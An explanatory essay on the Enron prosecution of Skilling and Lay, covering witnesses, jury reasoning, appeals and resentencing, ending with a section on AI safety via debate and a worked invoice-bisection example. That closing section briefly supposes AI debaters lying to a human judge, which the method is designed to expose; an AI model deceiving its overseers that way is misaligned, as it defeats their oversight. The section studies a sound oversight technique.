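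Fastow denied in court that the value of the LJM investors' share of the Cuiaba power plant had fallen as low as $100,000. Petrocelli then showed that Fastow had told those investors in September 2000 that it was worth only that much. According to a report carried by CorpWatch, Fastow answered, "I was trying to cheat my limited partners," and the courtroom laughed. The answer fitted what jurors already knew about Fastow, but it also meant that he had written a false document when it suited him.

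The jury never heard about another weakness in Fastow's evidence. In the government's handwritten interview notes, Fastow said he did not think he had discussed a "list" with Skilling. Prosecutors left this out of the summaries they gave the defence and never showed the page to Judge Lake. Prado called both omissions troubling. He could not tell whether Fastow meant Global Galactic or the talking points, but either reading would have helped Skilling, because prosecutors used the talking points to show that Skilling knew about Global Galactic. The appeals court declined to decide the matter because Lake had not considered it first.

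### Glisan's compelled testimony

Prosecutors wanted a witness as senior as Fastow who had not stolen from the company, and they found one in Ben Glisan, the former treasurer, who was in prison. He had pleaded guilty in September 2003 in return for a sentence of at most five years. His deal did not require him to cooperate, and Fox News' *Ex-Enron Exec to Testify in Barge Trial* reported that he began serving his sentence immediately.

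In early 2004 prosecutors ordered Glisan to testify before a grand jury. They gave him immunity, so he could no longer refuse to answer to avoid incriminating himself. They offered him nothing for his evidence, because the defence would have said he was "singing for his supper". They also chose not to meet him first, so that nobody could accuse them of coaching him. This put his account on record under oath before prosecutors could influence it, and the defence could compare it with any later version.

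At the trial two years later, Glisan testified that Skilling knew about Global Galactic. He also said he had told Lay about Enron's dire finances and then heard Lay assure the public that all was well. Jurors who believed Glisan did not need to infer what Lay knew from his job or share sales.

A bank's memo supports part of the account given by Glisan, Enron's treasurer. According to CNNMoney (2006), a banker wrote two days before Enron fired Fastow in October 2001 that Glisan "knows it's game over" if Enron lost its credit ratings. In the same week, Lay told employees that Enron's access to cash was "better than fine". The memo shows that Glisan understood the danger, but the only evidence that he had passed the warning on was his own account.

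Glisan was a better witness than Fastow, though not a perfect one. He had forfeited $938,000 when he pleaded guilty, and the charges against him had included pocketing money from one of Fastow's schemes. He had already admitted to a conspiracy, so he could hardly deny on the stand that there had been one. Lay said Glisan was under pressure to invent a story that would satisfy the government, but this was a weak reply because prosecutors had promised Glisan nothing for his testimony.

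### The order of the witnesses

Mark Koenig, the former head of investor relations, testified first because prosecutors thought he was credible and could explain Enron's businesses simply. He had pleaded guilty to helping others commit securities fraud. When Petrocelli suggested that the false statements listed in his plea did not amount to much, Koenig replied, "I wished that was all I did." His insistence on his own guilt made it harder for the defence to argue that there had been almost no crime at Enron.

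Rice and David Delainey, who ran EES, gave more direct evidence about what Skilling knew. EBS's staff had told Rice that the division would probably lose nearly $500 million in 2001, and at least $110 million even if everything went well. Skilling set the target at a loss of $65 million. Rice said he had warned Skilling that the targets were wrong, but that Skilling would not change them. Skilling later praised EBS to analysts. A chief executive may set a target that his managers think impossible, but if Rice did warn him, Skilling praised the division after hearing that its targets were wrong.

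Delainey described a meeting in Skilling's office on 29 March 2001 about moving more than $200 million of EES's losses into another division. According to Electricity Forum's *Risks for the Enron prosecutors*, Delainey said only that Skilling had let the move go ahead, not that he had ordered it. Skilling could explain that as accepting his managers' plan for a reorganisation. Delainey's claim that Skilling had told him to "bleed the contract issues over time" was harder to explain away, because this was an instruction to spread out a loss that Enron should have reported at once.

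Prosecutors also called Paula Rieker, Enron's corporate secretary, to describe what directors had said about Lay's borrowing, which avoided exposing the directors to a long cross-examination. She recalled one of them complaining that Lay was using Enron "like a damn ATM machine". A pipeline worker and a utility worker who had lost their savings also testified. They made the harm vivid but could say nothing about what the defendants knew.

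Prosecutors called Fastow in the middle of their case so that his weaknesses would not be the last thing jurors remembered. Hueston questioned him about his crimes before the defence could, and prepared him for Ramsey's argument, in his opening speech for Lay, that a man stealing from the house does not tell the boss. Prosecutors discussed with Fastow the idea that "the house" included Enron's shareholders. Under cross-examination he said, "We stole from Enron," and Petrocelli asked who "we" were. Fastow answered that senior managers had stolen by inflating profits, then collecting bonuses and selling stock at the higher price.

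Defence lawyers dropped the comparison from their closing speeches. But in his answer, which he had prepared with prosecutors, Fastow was arguing about what counts as stealing, and this added nothing to the evidence of what Skilling and Lay knew.

By then prosecutors may not have needed Fastow much. The Houston defence lawyer David Berg thought his testimony had become "almost irrelevant" because so many others had told the same story. Glisan was the last of the important insiders to testify, near the end of the testimony. Famous Trials wrongly calls him the final witness.

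### Skilling against his former colleagues

Skilling made the prosecution's task easier by not pleading ignorance. He agreed that he had made most of the disputed statements and approved most of the transactions, but argued that none of this was wrong, so he had to explain nearly everything Enron had done. Ignorance had recently failed as a defence for Bernard Ebbers, though it had worked for Richard Scrushy.

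Skilling testified for eight days. JURIST's *Ex-Enron CEO ends testimony after eight days on the stand* (2006) reported that Berkowitz concentrated on the conflicts between Skilling's testimony and that of his former colleagues. Some of these conflicts concerned only the meaning of a conversation, and no record could settle the one between Skilling and Vince Kaminski, a risk analyst. Kaminski had objected that an LJM hedge could fail if Enron's shares fell. He said Skilling had complained that his group "acted more like cops" and then moved it to another division. Skilling remembered congratulating Kaminski on the move and telling him not to worry because the company had "plenty of cops" already.

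Hueston thought that Skilling's denials became less believable as they multiplied. How far that is true depends on whether the witnesses had separate reasons to lie. Suppose a juror thinks that each of five witnesses has a one in five chance of giving false evidence. If the five chances are independent, the chance that all five are lying is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

If five insiders each had a one in five chance of lying, independently of the others, the chance that all five lied would be about one in 3,000. But if they would all lie for the same reason, such as fear of prosecutors, the chance stays close to one in five however many testify. Most of the insiders hoped that cooperating would earn them shorter sentences, so the number of witnesses alone is weaker evidence than Hueston suggested. Glisan's evidence was stronger than another cooperating witness's because prosecutors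 had promised him nothing.

Berkowitz also questioned Skilling about Photofete, a small company that Skilling's former girlfriend had started and that did most of its business with Enron. Skilling had invested in it without telling the board, which broke Enron's code of ethics. Berkowitz showed him a series of numbered cheques, most of them made out to the former girlfriend. Number 276 was dated 3 March 1998, but number 277 was dated 28 December 1997. Skilling could not explain the earlier date and said he did not recall whether he had backdated the cheque. He then asked what this had to do with fraud at Enron.

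The Photofete evidence had very little to do with the charges, none of which mentioned the company. Jurors who had to choose between Skilling's word and his former colleagues' could reasonably count it against him, since it suggested that he hid things when disclosure was inconvenient. But even if he had misled his board about a girlfriend's company, he could still have been telling the truth about EES.

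### Lay's cross-examination

Hueston's best evidence against Lay concerned Lay's claim that margin calls had forced him to sell Enron stock. Ramsey had told jurors that the whole case would rise or fall on that claim. It was also Lay's excuse for not mentioning his sales when he told employees that he had been buying stock, a statement that prosecutors had charged as a crime.

Lay had already admitted that his sale of 26 July 2001 was far larger than that day's margin call required. Hueston then listed the other money available to him on the same date. Lay could borrow $9.5 million on his secured credit lines and $2.25 million on unsecured ones, and he owned more than $13 million of other assets that he could sell. In millions of dollars, that comes to at least:

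9.5 + 2.25 + 13 = 24.75

Between then and 4 September, Lay sold $24 million of stock to Enron. "There were other options, Mr. Hueston," he conceded. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Lay had pledged Enron shares against much of his borrowing and his credit would have shrunk as their price fell, but it still undermines the claim that he had no choice. His lawyers had also said that selling his property in Aspen would be long and tedious. When he listed a lot there in January 2002, a buyer offered the full $10 million in cash within two days.

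Hueston began by questioning Lay about his contact with witnesses, which was not part of the charges. During the trial, Lay had telephoned two Goldman Sachs executives about a meeting in September 2001. Fastow had testified that Enron wanted to discuss selling itself at that meeting, while Lay said the bankers had come to warn him about a hostile takeover. Lay had also invited Kaminski for coffee nine days before Kaminski testified. When Hueston asked whether he had contacted witnesses to get his story straight, Lay stammered that he did not know that he had. He eventually said he had wanted to make sure his memory of the meetings matched theirs.

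Lay had also invested in Photofete, and did not remember telling the board. Pasha (2006), in *Lay, prosecutor clash at trial*, put his investment at $60,000, while Famous Trials gives $120,000. Lay said people should not be slaves to rules. This answer was damaging because he had written the code of conduct he was accused of breaking.

The table separates the evidence that bore on a charge from the evidence that mainly made the defendants look untrustworthy.

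| Subject of cross-examination | Bearing on the case |
|---|---|
| Skilling's attempt to sell stock on 6 September 2001 | Contradicted his sworn reason for the sale charged as insider trading |
| Skilling's conflicts with former colleagues | Bore directly on what he knew when he spoke |
| Lay's other sources of money | Weakened his excuse for a charged statement to employees |
| Employees' complaints to Lay about accounting "trickery" | Showed that he had heard warnings by October 2001, but not that he believed them |
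| Photofete | Credibility only |
| Lay's calls to possible witnesses | Mainly credibility |
| A sale of 500,000 Enron shares by the Lay family's foundation | Credibility only, because nobody had charged it and Lay said his wife had made the decision |

### Deliberate ignorance

Prosecutors did not have to prove that someone had told the defendants every important fact, because Judge Lake had instructed jurors that they could infer knowledge if a defendant had deliberately blinded himself to the obvious.

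Appeals courts want judges to give this instruction rarely, because jurors may misread it and convict a defendant who should have known about a crime but did not. A judge may give it only if there is evidence that the defendant strongly suspected a crime and took steps to avoid confirming it. Prado illustrated the danger with the case of a man who carried heroin on a flight from Germany to Mexico that stopped in Houston, and who said he had not known about the stop. The trial judge gave a similar instruction, and the appeals court overturned the conviction because there was no evidence that the man had avoided finding out. The jury might have convicted him merely because he should have checked his route.

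Kathryn Ruemmler used the instruction against Lay in her closing argument. She said he had chosen not to confront Fastow when the Wall Street Journal began asking about the partnerships, and had tried to stick "his head in the sand". In The Christian Science Monitor's *Enron judge eases way to guilty ruling*, Berg called the instruction "a ticking time bomb" that could get a conviction overturned on appeal.

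Skilling challenged the instruction on deliberate ignorance on appeal, without success. His lawyers argued that nobody had accused him of avoiding the facts, and that his defence "was not that he was unaware of fraud, but that there was no fraud". Judge Prado replied that the instruction had therefore done no harm, since jurors would not convict Skilling for failing to learn things he admitted knowing. The instruction also applied only to whether he knew about the acts. Jurors still had to find that he intended to defraud, and Judge Lake had told them that carelessness was not enough to prove intent.

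The reasoning is sound for most of the case but too simple for the side deals, because Skilling denied knowing about them. Even there, the instruction on deliberate ignorance could hardly have misled the jury. Fastow said that Skilling had personally promised him that LJM would not lose money. Skilling could not have been deliberately ignorant of his own promise, so the question was whether Fastow was telling the truth.

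The instruction mattered more for Lay, who paid less attention to detail. Its fairness to him is doubtful, since he had responded to Watkins's warning by asking for an inquiry. The appeals court never considered the question because Lay died in July 2006.

### Coerced pleas and missing witnesses

According to Michigan Public (2006), nearly a dozen prosecution witnesses had worked at the level just below Skilling and Lay. Petrocelli told jurors that most of the executives who pleaded guilty were innocent and had given in for the sake of their families. In his closing speech, he asked how many times prosecutors had asked their witnesses about being in a conspiracy, and answered, "None. Zero." He accused the government of creating evidence after the fact.

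The charge against Lea Fastow makes this argument more plausible, but it explains some witnesses better than others. Koenig cried on the stand when Petrocelli asked about his children, yet he said that he was guilty and no longer afraid of the government. Andrew Fastow had certainly committed serious crimes, whatever pressure made him admit them, so the doubt was whether he had told the truth about other people.

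The more serious complaint was about people who never testified. In April 2005, Skilling's lawyers wrote to 144 potential witnesses to ask for meetings, and two agreed. They sent 138 more letters in May, and two more agreed. Prosecutors had named more than 100 people as co-conspirators and kept the grand jury investigation open. Skilling's side said this had frightened everyone connected with Enron. Lay testified that possible witnesses refused to talk to the defence once the FBI had contacted them, CFO reported.

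Judge Lake took this seriously and wrote to 38 people to say that prosecutors would not punish them for helping Skilling. Only one more came forward. The rest may have had other reasons to stay away, or may have trusted the prosecutors less than the judge did. Lake thought it reasonably likely that many were guilty of related crimes and did not want to incriminate themselves. Prado found that remark troubling, because innocent people may also be afraid to testify, but he decided it had not made the trial unfair.

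Skilling's lawyers also alleged particular threats, and the appeals court rejected each one:

- An FBI agent had warned the lawyer for a former Enron employee about talking to "bad guys". The lawyer testified that many factors had shaped his advice, and he was not sure whether the agent meant the defendants or their lawyers.
- Another lawyer admitted that the government's possible displeasure had influenced his advice to several clients, but said that prosecutors had never told them to avoid the defence.
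- A prosecutor had suggested that Rice dismiss one of his lawyers, who was talking to Skilling's side. The government said it was worried about a conflict of interest, and another of Rice's lawyers said the message had not affected his decision.
- An FBI agent had told the lawyer for a former Enron spokesman that testifying for the defence in another trial was not in his client's interest. The spokesman testified anyway.

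Skilling had to show that the government had substantially interfered with a witness's free choice, and the appeals court would overturn Lake's findings only if they were clearly wrong. The court found no direct evidence of intimidation. But two lawyers had said that fear of the government was, or might have been, one of their reasons, so the decision does not prove that the jury heard from a fair selection of Enron's executives.

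Skilling also accused prosecutors of hiding helpful evidence in a file of several hundred million pages. Prado answered that the file was electronic and searchable, and that prosecutors had provided indexes and a set of the documents they considered important to either side. Skilling's lawyers had a stronger point about some of Fastow's interview notes, but they damaged their case by quoting other notes out of context. They took one note to mean that every lawyer knew about the secret Raptor bargain, when Fastow was talking about the lack of a business reason for the $41 million put.

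Prosecutors had also told jurors that Fastow had no reason to lie because he would serve at least ten years. After the trial, a judge sentenced him to about six. Prado held that prosecutors had concealed nothing, because a 2005 Supreme Court decision had left judges free to give a shorter sentence and Skilling's lawyers should have known that. His ruling answers the legal complaint, but jurors had still weighed Fastow's testimony after being told something false about his sentence.

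## What the jury and the appeal courts relied on

The jury deliberated for about 34 hours, according to The American Attorney Magazine's *Inside the biggest criminal trial of the year with the jury consultants* (2006). It convicted Skilling and Lay on every count except nine of the ten insider trading counts against Skilling.

| Offence | Skilling | Lay |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | Guilty | Guilty |
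| Securities fraud | Guilty on all 12 counts | Guilty on all 3 counts |
| Wire fraud | No counts | Guilty on both counts |
| False statements to auditors | Guilty on all 5 counts | No counts |
| Insider trading | Guilty on 1 count, not guilty on 9 | No counts |

The jurors convicted Skilling on the Raptors, the SEC filings and the letters to auditors, even though these charges all depended on Enron's accounts. They acquitted him on nine counts concerning share sales, though nobody needed to understand accounting to see when he had sold and for how much.

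The government's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Verrilli, Raman and colleagues, 2012) explained that jurors had to find that Skilling used inside information in deciding to sell. On those nine counts, prosecutors had no direct proof of his reasons for selling, and he had made one of the sales under a long-term written contract. For the September 2001 sale, they had his recorded call to the broker and his false explanation to the SEC, and the jury convicted him.

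The verdict alone reveals little about what the jurors relied on. It was a general verdict, so they answered "guilty" or "not guilty" on each count without giving reasons. On the conspiracy count they could choose among three possible aims, and Judge Prado conceded in his 2009 opinion for the appeals court that nobody could know which one they had relied on.

The verdicts on the securities fraud counts are not much clearer. Judge Lake told jurors that if they convicted Skilling of conspiracy, they could also hold him responsible for securities fraud committed by his fellow conspirators. So a guilty verdict on a count about a quarterly report could mean that the jury thought Skilling knew the report was false, or only that it thought a fellow conspirator did. Lake also barred the lawyers on both sides from asking jurors what had persuaded them.

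### What the jurors remembered

Several jurors talked to reporters, many of them in a group interview at the courthouse on the day of the verdict. Their accounts are useful but not very reliable, because the jurors had just convicted two famous men and had good reason to describe their work as careful, and because people interviewed together tend to agree.

Jurors said they began by choosing a forewoman, Deborah Smith, who worked in human resources. They then read the indictment and the judge's instructions and went through every count looking for reasonable doubt, according to newspaper interviews reproduced in Off the Kuff's blog post *The Enron jury*. In Goodwyn's radio report *Jurors Weigh In on Enron Trial Testimony*, the juror Wendy Vaughan compared the evidence to a puzzle of 25,000 pieces dumped on a table.

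The jury room held more than 20 boxes of exhibits. Freddy Delgado, a juror and school principal, said the jurors turned to the boxes whenever they were in doubt. They also compared their notes from the trial to decide whether they believed each witness. Another juror, Doug Baggett, thought no single witness could have won the case.

This was slower than catching the defendants in one obvious lie. It also helps answer the defence's complaint that prosecutors had pressured witnesses into testifying. In *Evidence against Skilling, Lay irrefutable, jurors say*, Hart (2006) quotes Delgado's reply that prosecutors could not have made all the witnesses tell the same story and point to the same documents. He was right that documents from 2000 and 2001 could not have been written to please prosecutors. But the witnesses had reread many of those documents before they testified, so some of the agreement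 that impressed him may have come from their preparation.

Several jurors named Ben Glisan, the former treasurer, and Mark Koenig, the former head of investor relations, as the most effective witnesses. Some of the jurors' reasons had little to do with checking evidence. Delgado liked that Glisan looked straight at Skilling and Lay while he testified, which a confident liar can also do.

The jurors trusted Andrew Fastow much less. Delgado said they knew Fastow wasn't credible, and was disgusted that he had involved his own children in a scandal. Don Martin was milder, saying in Reuters' *Enron jurors say pair's defence fell* that they had discounted some of what Fastow told them. The difference matters because Fastow was the main witness to the promises Skilling allegedly made about the LJM deals. Jurors who rejected everything he said would have had little reason to think those sales were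 shams.

Testifying did not help Skilling and Lay. Skilling could recite the details of complicated deals but often said he could not remember the damaging conversations his former colleagues described. Goodwyn, who was in court, saw jurors roll their eyes when Skilling told them Enron regarded accounting mistakes of tens of millions of dollars as rounding errors. Lay quarrelled with his own lawyer, and Vaughan said Lay's manner had made her question his character.

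Jurors told Hart that a key moment came when Lay testified to selling $70 million of Enron stock in 2001. Prosecutors had not charged him with insider trading. The sales were relevant to his statement that he had been buying shares, but Martin called them a disgrace and Delgado said they showed what kind of person Lay was. At least some jurors seem to have judged his character as well as his statements.

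A few of the jurors' comments suggest that they may have applied the wrong legal test. Judge Lake had told them that carelessness was not enough to convict, but Smith asked how Skilling and Lay could have failed to see what was happening "if they were in the same country". Carolyn Kuchera, a payroll manager, said that jurors with full-time jobs had gone back to work after court and had always been accountable, and that Enron's employees deserved the same from their executives.

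Smith and Kuchera may only have been explaining why they did not believe that the executives were ignorant, which would have been a proper reason to convict. The acquittals support this kinder reading, because they suggest that the jurors probably understood the burden of proof. Jurors told Goodwyn that the government had not proved the nine insider trading counts, though they did not consider Skilling innocent of them.

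### Whether the simple message won the case

The American Attorney Magazine reported that jurors had embraced the message about lies and choices, but its evidence was thin. It quoted only one juror, Dana Fernandez, a court clerk, who said, "I felt they did lie." There is better evidence that simplification helped from another juror, Kathy Harrison, a teacher, who said she had known very little but felt able to make an educated decision. Jurors also credited the lawyers on both sides with making the case understandable.

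In October 2005 the prosecutor Hueston and a colleague met a jury consultant, Jo-Ellan Dimitrius, and a graphic artist, Juliet Huck, to turn the case into pictures and short phrases. One slide showed Lay's photograph under the headline "Lay Lies About Bad News". Dimitrius had struggled to work out from the accounting jargon what Skilling and Lay had done wrong. She said she found her theme when Hueston contrasted what Lay did with what he said.

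The defence's research suggests that prosecutors might have won with a worse presentation. Months before the trial, Lay's lawyers argued both sides of the case to eight groups of ten Houston residents. Seven groups voted to convict him and one could not agree. Skilling's lawyers did the same with four groups of twelve, and three of those groups voted to convict him. Lay's jury consultant, Robert Hirschhorn, said the biggest problem was the belief that a chief executive, like a ship's captain, knows everything. The lawyers tried comparing Lay to the secretary of the Navy, who could not know where every ship was sailing.

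The prosecutors' survey found the same suspicion outside Texas. In Houston, 63% of respondents thought Skilling and Lay were definitely or probably guilty, compared with 68% in Phoenix. The prosecution therefore had a large advantage before Hueston gave his opening speech. But the mock trials do not show that simplicity was useless, because lawyers also have to simplify a four-month trial to fit it into a few hours.

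### The bank case and Lay's death

While the jury deliberated, Judge Lake tried Lay without a jury on the four counts about his personal bank loans. According to Texas Monthly's *Guilty Pleasure*, the trial lasted four days, and Lake waited to announce his verdict until immediately after the jury returned its own. He found Lay guilty of one count of bank fraud and three of making false statements to banks. The government later told the Supreme Court that the jury had convicted Lay on ten counts, but the jury had decided only six of them.

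Lay died of a heart attack on 5 July 2006, before Lake had sentenced him. On 17 October Lake threw out all ten convictions and dismissed the indictment. He explained in the Southern District of Texas case *United States v. Lay* that appeals court precedent required this. When a defendant dies before his first appeal is over, courts in that region treat the prosecution as if it had never happened. They reason that the state should not finally label a person guilty until he has had the chance to appeal, and that it cannot punish the dead.

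Prosecutors did not dispute that the rule applied. They asked Lake to wait until 23 October, the date set for sentencing, so that Congress could consider changing the law before Lay's estate escaped a claim for tens of millions of dollars. Lake refused. He also rejected a request for compensation from a man who said he was one of Lay's victims, because the relevant laws let a judge order compensation only when sentencing someone.

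The government gave notice of an appeal and then withdrew it, as JURIST's *DOJ drops appeal of dismissed Lay* (2006) reported. It could still sue in civil court, where the standard of proof is lower. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Kenneth L. Lay* (2006) records a $13 million claim against the estate.

Lay's death also meant that the appeal courts reviewed only the case against Skilling. The charges against Lay had depended mostly on what he told employees, analysts and a rating agency in a few weeks of 2001, while Enron's accounts played a much larger part in the case against Skilling.

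### The Supreme Court's ruling

Skilling lost his first appeal against his convictions in January 2009, but the Supreme Court agreed to hear his case. In *Skilling v. United States*, decided in June 2010, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that prosecutors had misused the honest-services fraud law.

Congress had passed that law in 1988, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that mail fraud covered only money and property. The law made it a crime to deprive someone of "the intangible right of honest services", but did not define the phrase. The government wanted it to cover employees who secretly put their own financial interests first. Ginsburg answered that this reading left too many questions unresolved, such as how large the conflict of interest had to be and what the employee had to disclose. Most of the older cases had involved bribes or kickbacks, so the majority limited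 the law to those. Three justices disagreed with narrowing the law this way and would have held it unconstitutionally vague.

Prosecutors had offered the jury three possible aims for the conspiracy. One of them was not a crime on the facts they alleged, because Skilling had taken no payments from outsiders in exchange for lying about Enron. The Supreme Court left the conviction in place and sent the case back to the appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, to decide whether the mistake had been harmless.

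A majority of the justices also rejected Skilling's claim that he could not get a fair trial in Houston, partly because jurors prejudiced against him were unlikely to have acquitted him on nine counts. In a partial dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that prosecutors had put little emphasis on those counts. The majority answered that prosecutors had argued one of them, count 50, in detail, and quoted their closing argument about the September 2001 sale. But the government's 2012 brief listed that sale under count 51, the only insider trading count on which the jury convicted Skilling. If the brief is right, the majority's best example came from a conviction, not an acquittal. The acquittals are still some evidence that the jurors were careful, but weaker than the majority thought.

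### The five schemes

When the case returned to the Fifth Circuit, Prado (2011), in *United States v. Skilling*, had to decide whether the jury would have convicted without the invalid theory. In 2009 he had written that the conspiracy conviction would have to be overturned if any of the conspiracy's three aims was invalid, but the Supreme Court had since made clear that this was wrong. The Fifth Circuit now also abandoned its older test, under which it had often overturned verdicts when nobody could tell which theory the jury had used.

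Under the new test, the judges had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the verdict would have been the same without the mistake. The mistake was not harmless if the record contained evidence that could rationally have led a jury to acquit Skilling of conspiring to commit securities fraud. So the opinion is a useful record of the five parts of the case that the three judges thought left no room for doubt.

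| Scheme | Important evidence | Accounting a juror needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moving EES's losses into Wholesale | Delainey, who ran EES, said he had warned Skilling that the move had no real business purpose and was meant to hide losses | A lot. The losses had to belong to EES, and mark-to-market rules had to require it to report them |
| Calling Wholesale a "logistics company" | Skilling had forbidden managers to say "trading company" or "traders", often because of the effect on the share price | Very little. Jurors needed to know where the profits came from |
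| The Cuiaba and Nigerian barge deals | Fastow said Skilling had promised that LJM would not lose money | One rule, that a company has not really sold something if it has promised the buyer against loss |
| Hiding EBS's losses | Managers had told Skilling to expect a loss of $146 million in a quarter with a target of $30 million | Some. Jurors had to separate the main business from one-off deals |
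| Using reserves to raise profit for the fourth quarter of 2000 | An accountant said he had released the money on Skilling's orders without considering the right amount | Some. Jurors had to know when a company may release a reserve |

Only the logistics claim was close to being a simple lie. The EES scheme, which the opinion discussed first, depended on a disputed accounting question. The prosecution offered no accounting expert, so Prado relied largely on insiders such as David Delainey to find that the losses were real. Delainey's warning was strong evidence that Skilling knew the purpose of the move, but Delainey was a cooperating witness.

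The reserves raised an accounting question, but it caused little trouble because witnesses on both sides agreed on the rule. Enron's outside auditor had told Skilling that it was wrong to move reserves into profit after the end of the accounting period. Skilling's own accounting expert admitted that releasing reserves to hit an earnings target would be wrong. Jurors could accept the rule and concentrate on what Skilling had ordered.

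The LJM deals are the weakest of the five. Prado wrote that Skilling's personal involvement in them was "not controverted" (not disputed). But taking part in a sale is not a crime, and Skilling did dispute the promise to Fastow that would have made the sales false. Glisan's testimony about the Global Galactic list gave Fastow some support. Even so, much of the evidence that the court called overwhelming came from Fastow, the witness the jurors had trusted least.

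The court could reach its decision without the hardest accounting in the case. It declined to rely on the other dozen or so deals between Enron and the LJM partnerships, although it thought the evidence of fraud in them was strong. The Raptors appear in its reasoning mainly because EBS had used one of them to hedge its stake in Avici and so reach an earnings target.

### The two simple stories the court left out

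More surprisingly, the court also declined to rely on the two stories in the trial that were easiest to follow: the extra penny of profit for the fourth quarter of 1999 and the reserves that Enron used to beat the estimate for the second quarter of 2000. Koenig had told the jury both stories at the start, and the jurors later praised him as one of the best witnesses. Prado thought the evidence was strong enough to convict but didn't prove the mistake harmless.

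He did not explain what was missing, but it was probably testimony as direct as the accountant's about the fourth quarter of 2000. Without that, a jury could still have believed that the earlier reserve had been too large and that Enron was entitled to reduce it. Koenig had not explained where the extra penny came from. Both stories were easy to understand, but an innocent explanation was still possible.

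The stories may still have persuaded the jurors, who may have found the extra penny more convincing than anything on the court's list. The appeal judges were asking whether any rational jury could have acquitted Skilling, and they had months to study the transcripts. The jurors gave no reasons on any count, so the appeal cannot show what persuaded them.

### Objections to the ruling

Prado described testimony on each scheme and named some of the witnesses, so *The Fifth Circuit punts on the Skilling case again*, a hostile blog post, is wrong to say that the court called the evidence overwhelming without citing any of it. The post's better point is that prosecutors called no expert to show that Enron's accounting was false. The lack of expert testimony hardly affects the logistics claim, but it matters for the EES losses, where the court treated the accounting as settled.

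The post also argues that honest-services fraud may have played a larger part than the court said. Prosecutors had spent time on Skilling's investment in Photofete, and hiding that investment from Enron's board fits the invalid honest-services theory better than securities fraud. Prado counted only one reference linking Skilling to the theory in the prosecution's opening and closing speeches. But jurors could have connected the Photofete evidence with Skilling's duty to Enron without a prosecutor telling them to.

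Skilling had a more serious complaint about how the court treated his own testimony. Prado gave it no weight unless other evidence supported it, reasoning that the jury must have disbelieved Skilling because it convicted him. But the jury might have convicted him of conspiracy on the invalid theory. Jurors could have decided that he was lying about Photofete or his promises to Fastow and still believed him when he said that people had told him the EES transfer followed the rules.

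The government replied that the court had discussed Skilling's testimony on only two of the five schemes. It also pointed to count 25, on which the jury had convicted him of securities fraud for his false explanation of the EES transfer. This second point is a good answer, because jurors who had rejected that explanation would almost certainly have rejected it again on the conspiracy count. Lake's instruction about fellow conspirators weakens the point slightly, because it let jurors use a finding of conspiracy to convict him on the other counts. But Skilling had given the explanation himself, so jurors had little need to hold him responsible for someone else's fraud.

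In 2010 the Seventh Circuit had been less willing to excuse the same kind of mistake. It reviewed the fraud convictions of the newspaper owner Conrad Black and his colleagues, whose jury had also heard an invalid honest-services theory. The court upheld one count and overturned another, although it thought an acquittal on the second would have been unlikely. Skilling argued that the Fifth Circuit should have been as strict. The government answered that the evidence against him was stronger.

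The Fifth Circuit probably reached the right result. The five schemes were largely independent, and the government argued that any one of them was enough to support the conspiracy conviction. An objection to Fastow's evidence therefore did not answer the allegations about the logistics claim or the reserves. At a hearing in 2008, Skilling's lawyer said that there were certainly acts of securities fraud in the case. The defence later explained that he meant only that the government had presented evidence of them. The Supreme Court declined to hear Skilling a second time.

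### The shorter sentence

Lake had originally sentenced Skilling to 24 years and four months in prison. In 2013 he reduced the sentence to 14 years. Skilling agreed to drop all his appeals and other litigation, and the government could then distribute about $42 million of his money to Enron's victims.

This looks as though Skilling bought ten years of freedom, but most of the reduction had nothing to do with the agreement. In 2009 the appeals court had ruled that Lake was wrong to increase the sentence for endangering a "financial institution", because Enron's pension plan was not one. Fortune's *Enron the real story behind Jeff Skilling's big sentence reduction* (2013) made this point at the time. According to CBS News' *Ex-Enron CEO Skilling Resentenced To 14 Years*, the agreement itself was worth about 20 months. The rest of the reduction, in months, was:

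292 − 168 − 20 = 104

That is a little under nine years, close to the Department of Justice's estimate of how much the 2009 ruling had shortened the recommended sentence.

The agreement also made it harder to judge how sound the case was. Skilling had been preparing to ask for a new trial over evidence that prosecutors had kept from him, including the missing page of Fastow's interview notes. Because he gave up his remaining claims, Lake never had to rule on whether that evidence justified a new trial. Skilling left federal custody in February 2019, at 65.

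## How AI debate reduces a dispute to one checkable step

The idea behind AI debate is that a judge who cannot follow a whole argument can still check one small piece of it, much as jurors could check Skilling's call to his broker without mastering Enron's accounts. Developers often train AI systems by having people rate their answers and rewarding high ratings. This works poorly when the answers are too hard for people to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, proposed making two AI systems argue instead.

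Two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. This kind of debate is mainly a training method. Once the systems have learned to give answers that survive criticism, a user can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

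The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a debater does best by telling the truth. Irving and his colleagues gave some reasons to believe this, but said that only experiments could show whether it holds in a particular setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday, one recommending Alaska and the other Bali. Alaska's supporter points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bali's supporter replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater gives its best reply to the last point instead of listing every argument about beaches and weather, so a single line of argument between two strong debaters is evidence about the lines they left out. Similarly, a beginner who cannot tell whether a move in Go is good can watch two experts play on from it and see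 who wins.

### An example with 1,024 invoices

Suppose a company claims its 1,024 invoices add up to $2,057,000, and a critic says this is too high. In each round, the company splits the disputed invoices in half and states a total for each half. The judge checks that the two totals add up to the disputed total. The critic then picks the half whose total it denies, and the next round covers only that half. The table shows some rounds of such a debate.

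| Round | Invoices still in dispute | Claimant's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,024 | $2,057,000 | $2,048,000 |
| 1 | 512 | $1,028,400 | $1,019,400 |
| 2 | 256 | $520,800 | $511,800 |
| 3 | 128 | $263,300 | $254,300 |
| 9 | 2 | $12,900 | $3,900 |
| 10 | 1 | $10,000 | $1,000 |

After ten rounds one invoice remains, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The judge looks at it, sees $1,000 instead of $10,000, and rules for the critic. The judge has done ten additions and read one invoice. With just over a million invoices, the debate would take only twenty rounds.

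The claimant cannot hide an error by choosing the totals cleverly. If the overall total is $9,000 too high and the two halves add up to it, the errors in the halves must add up to $9,000, so at least one half is wrong. The same holds in every later round. An honest claimant gives true totals, so a critic who wrongly denies them ends up at an invoice that matches the claim, and loses.

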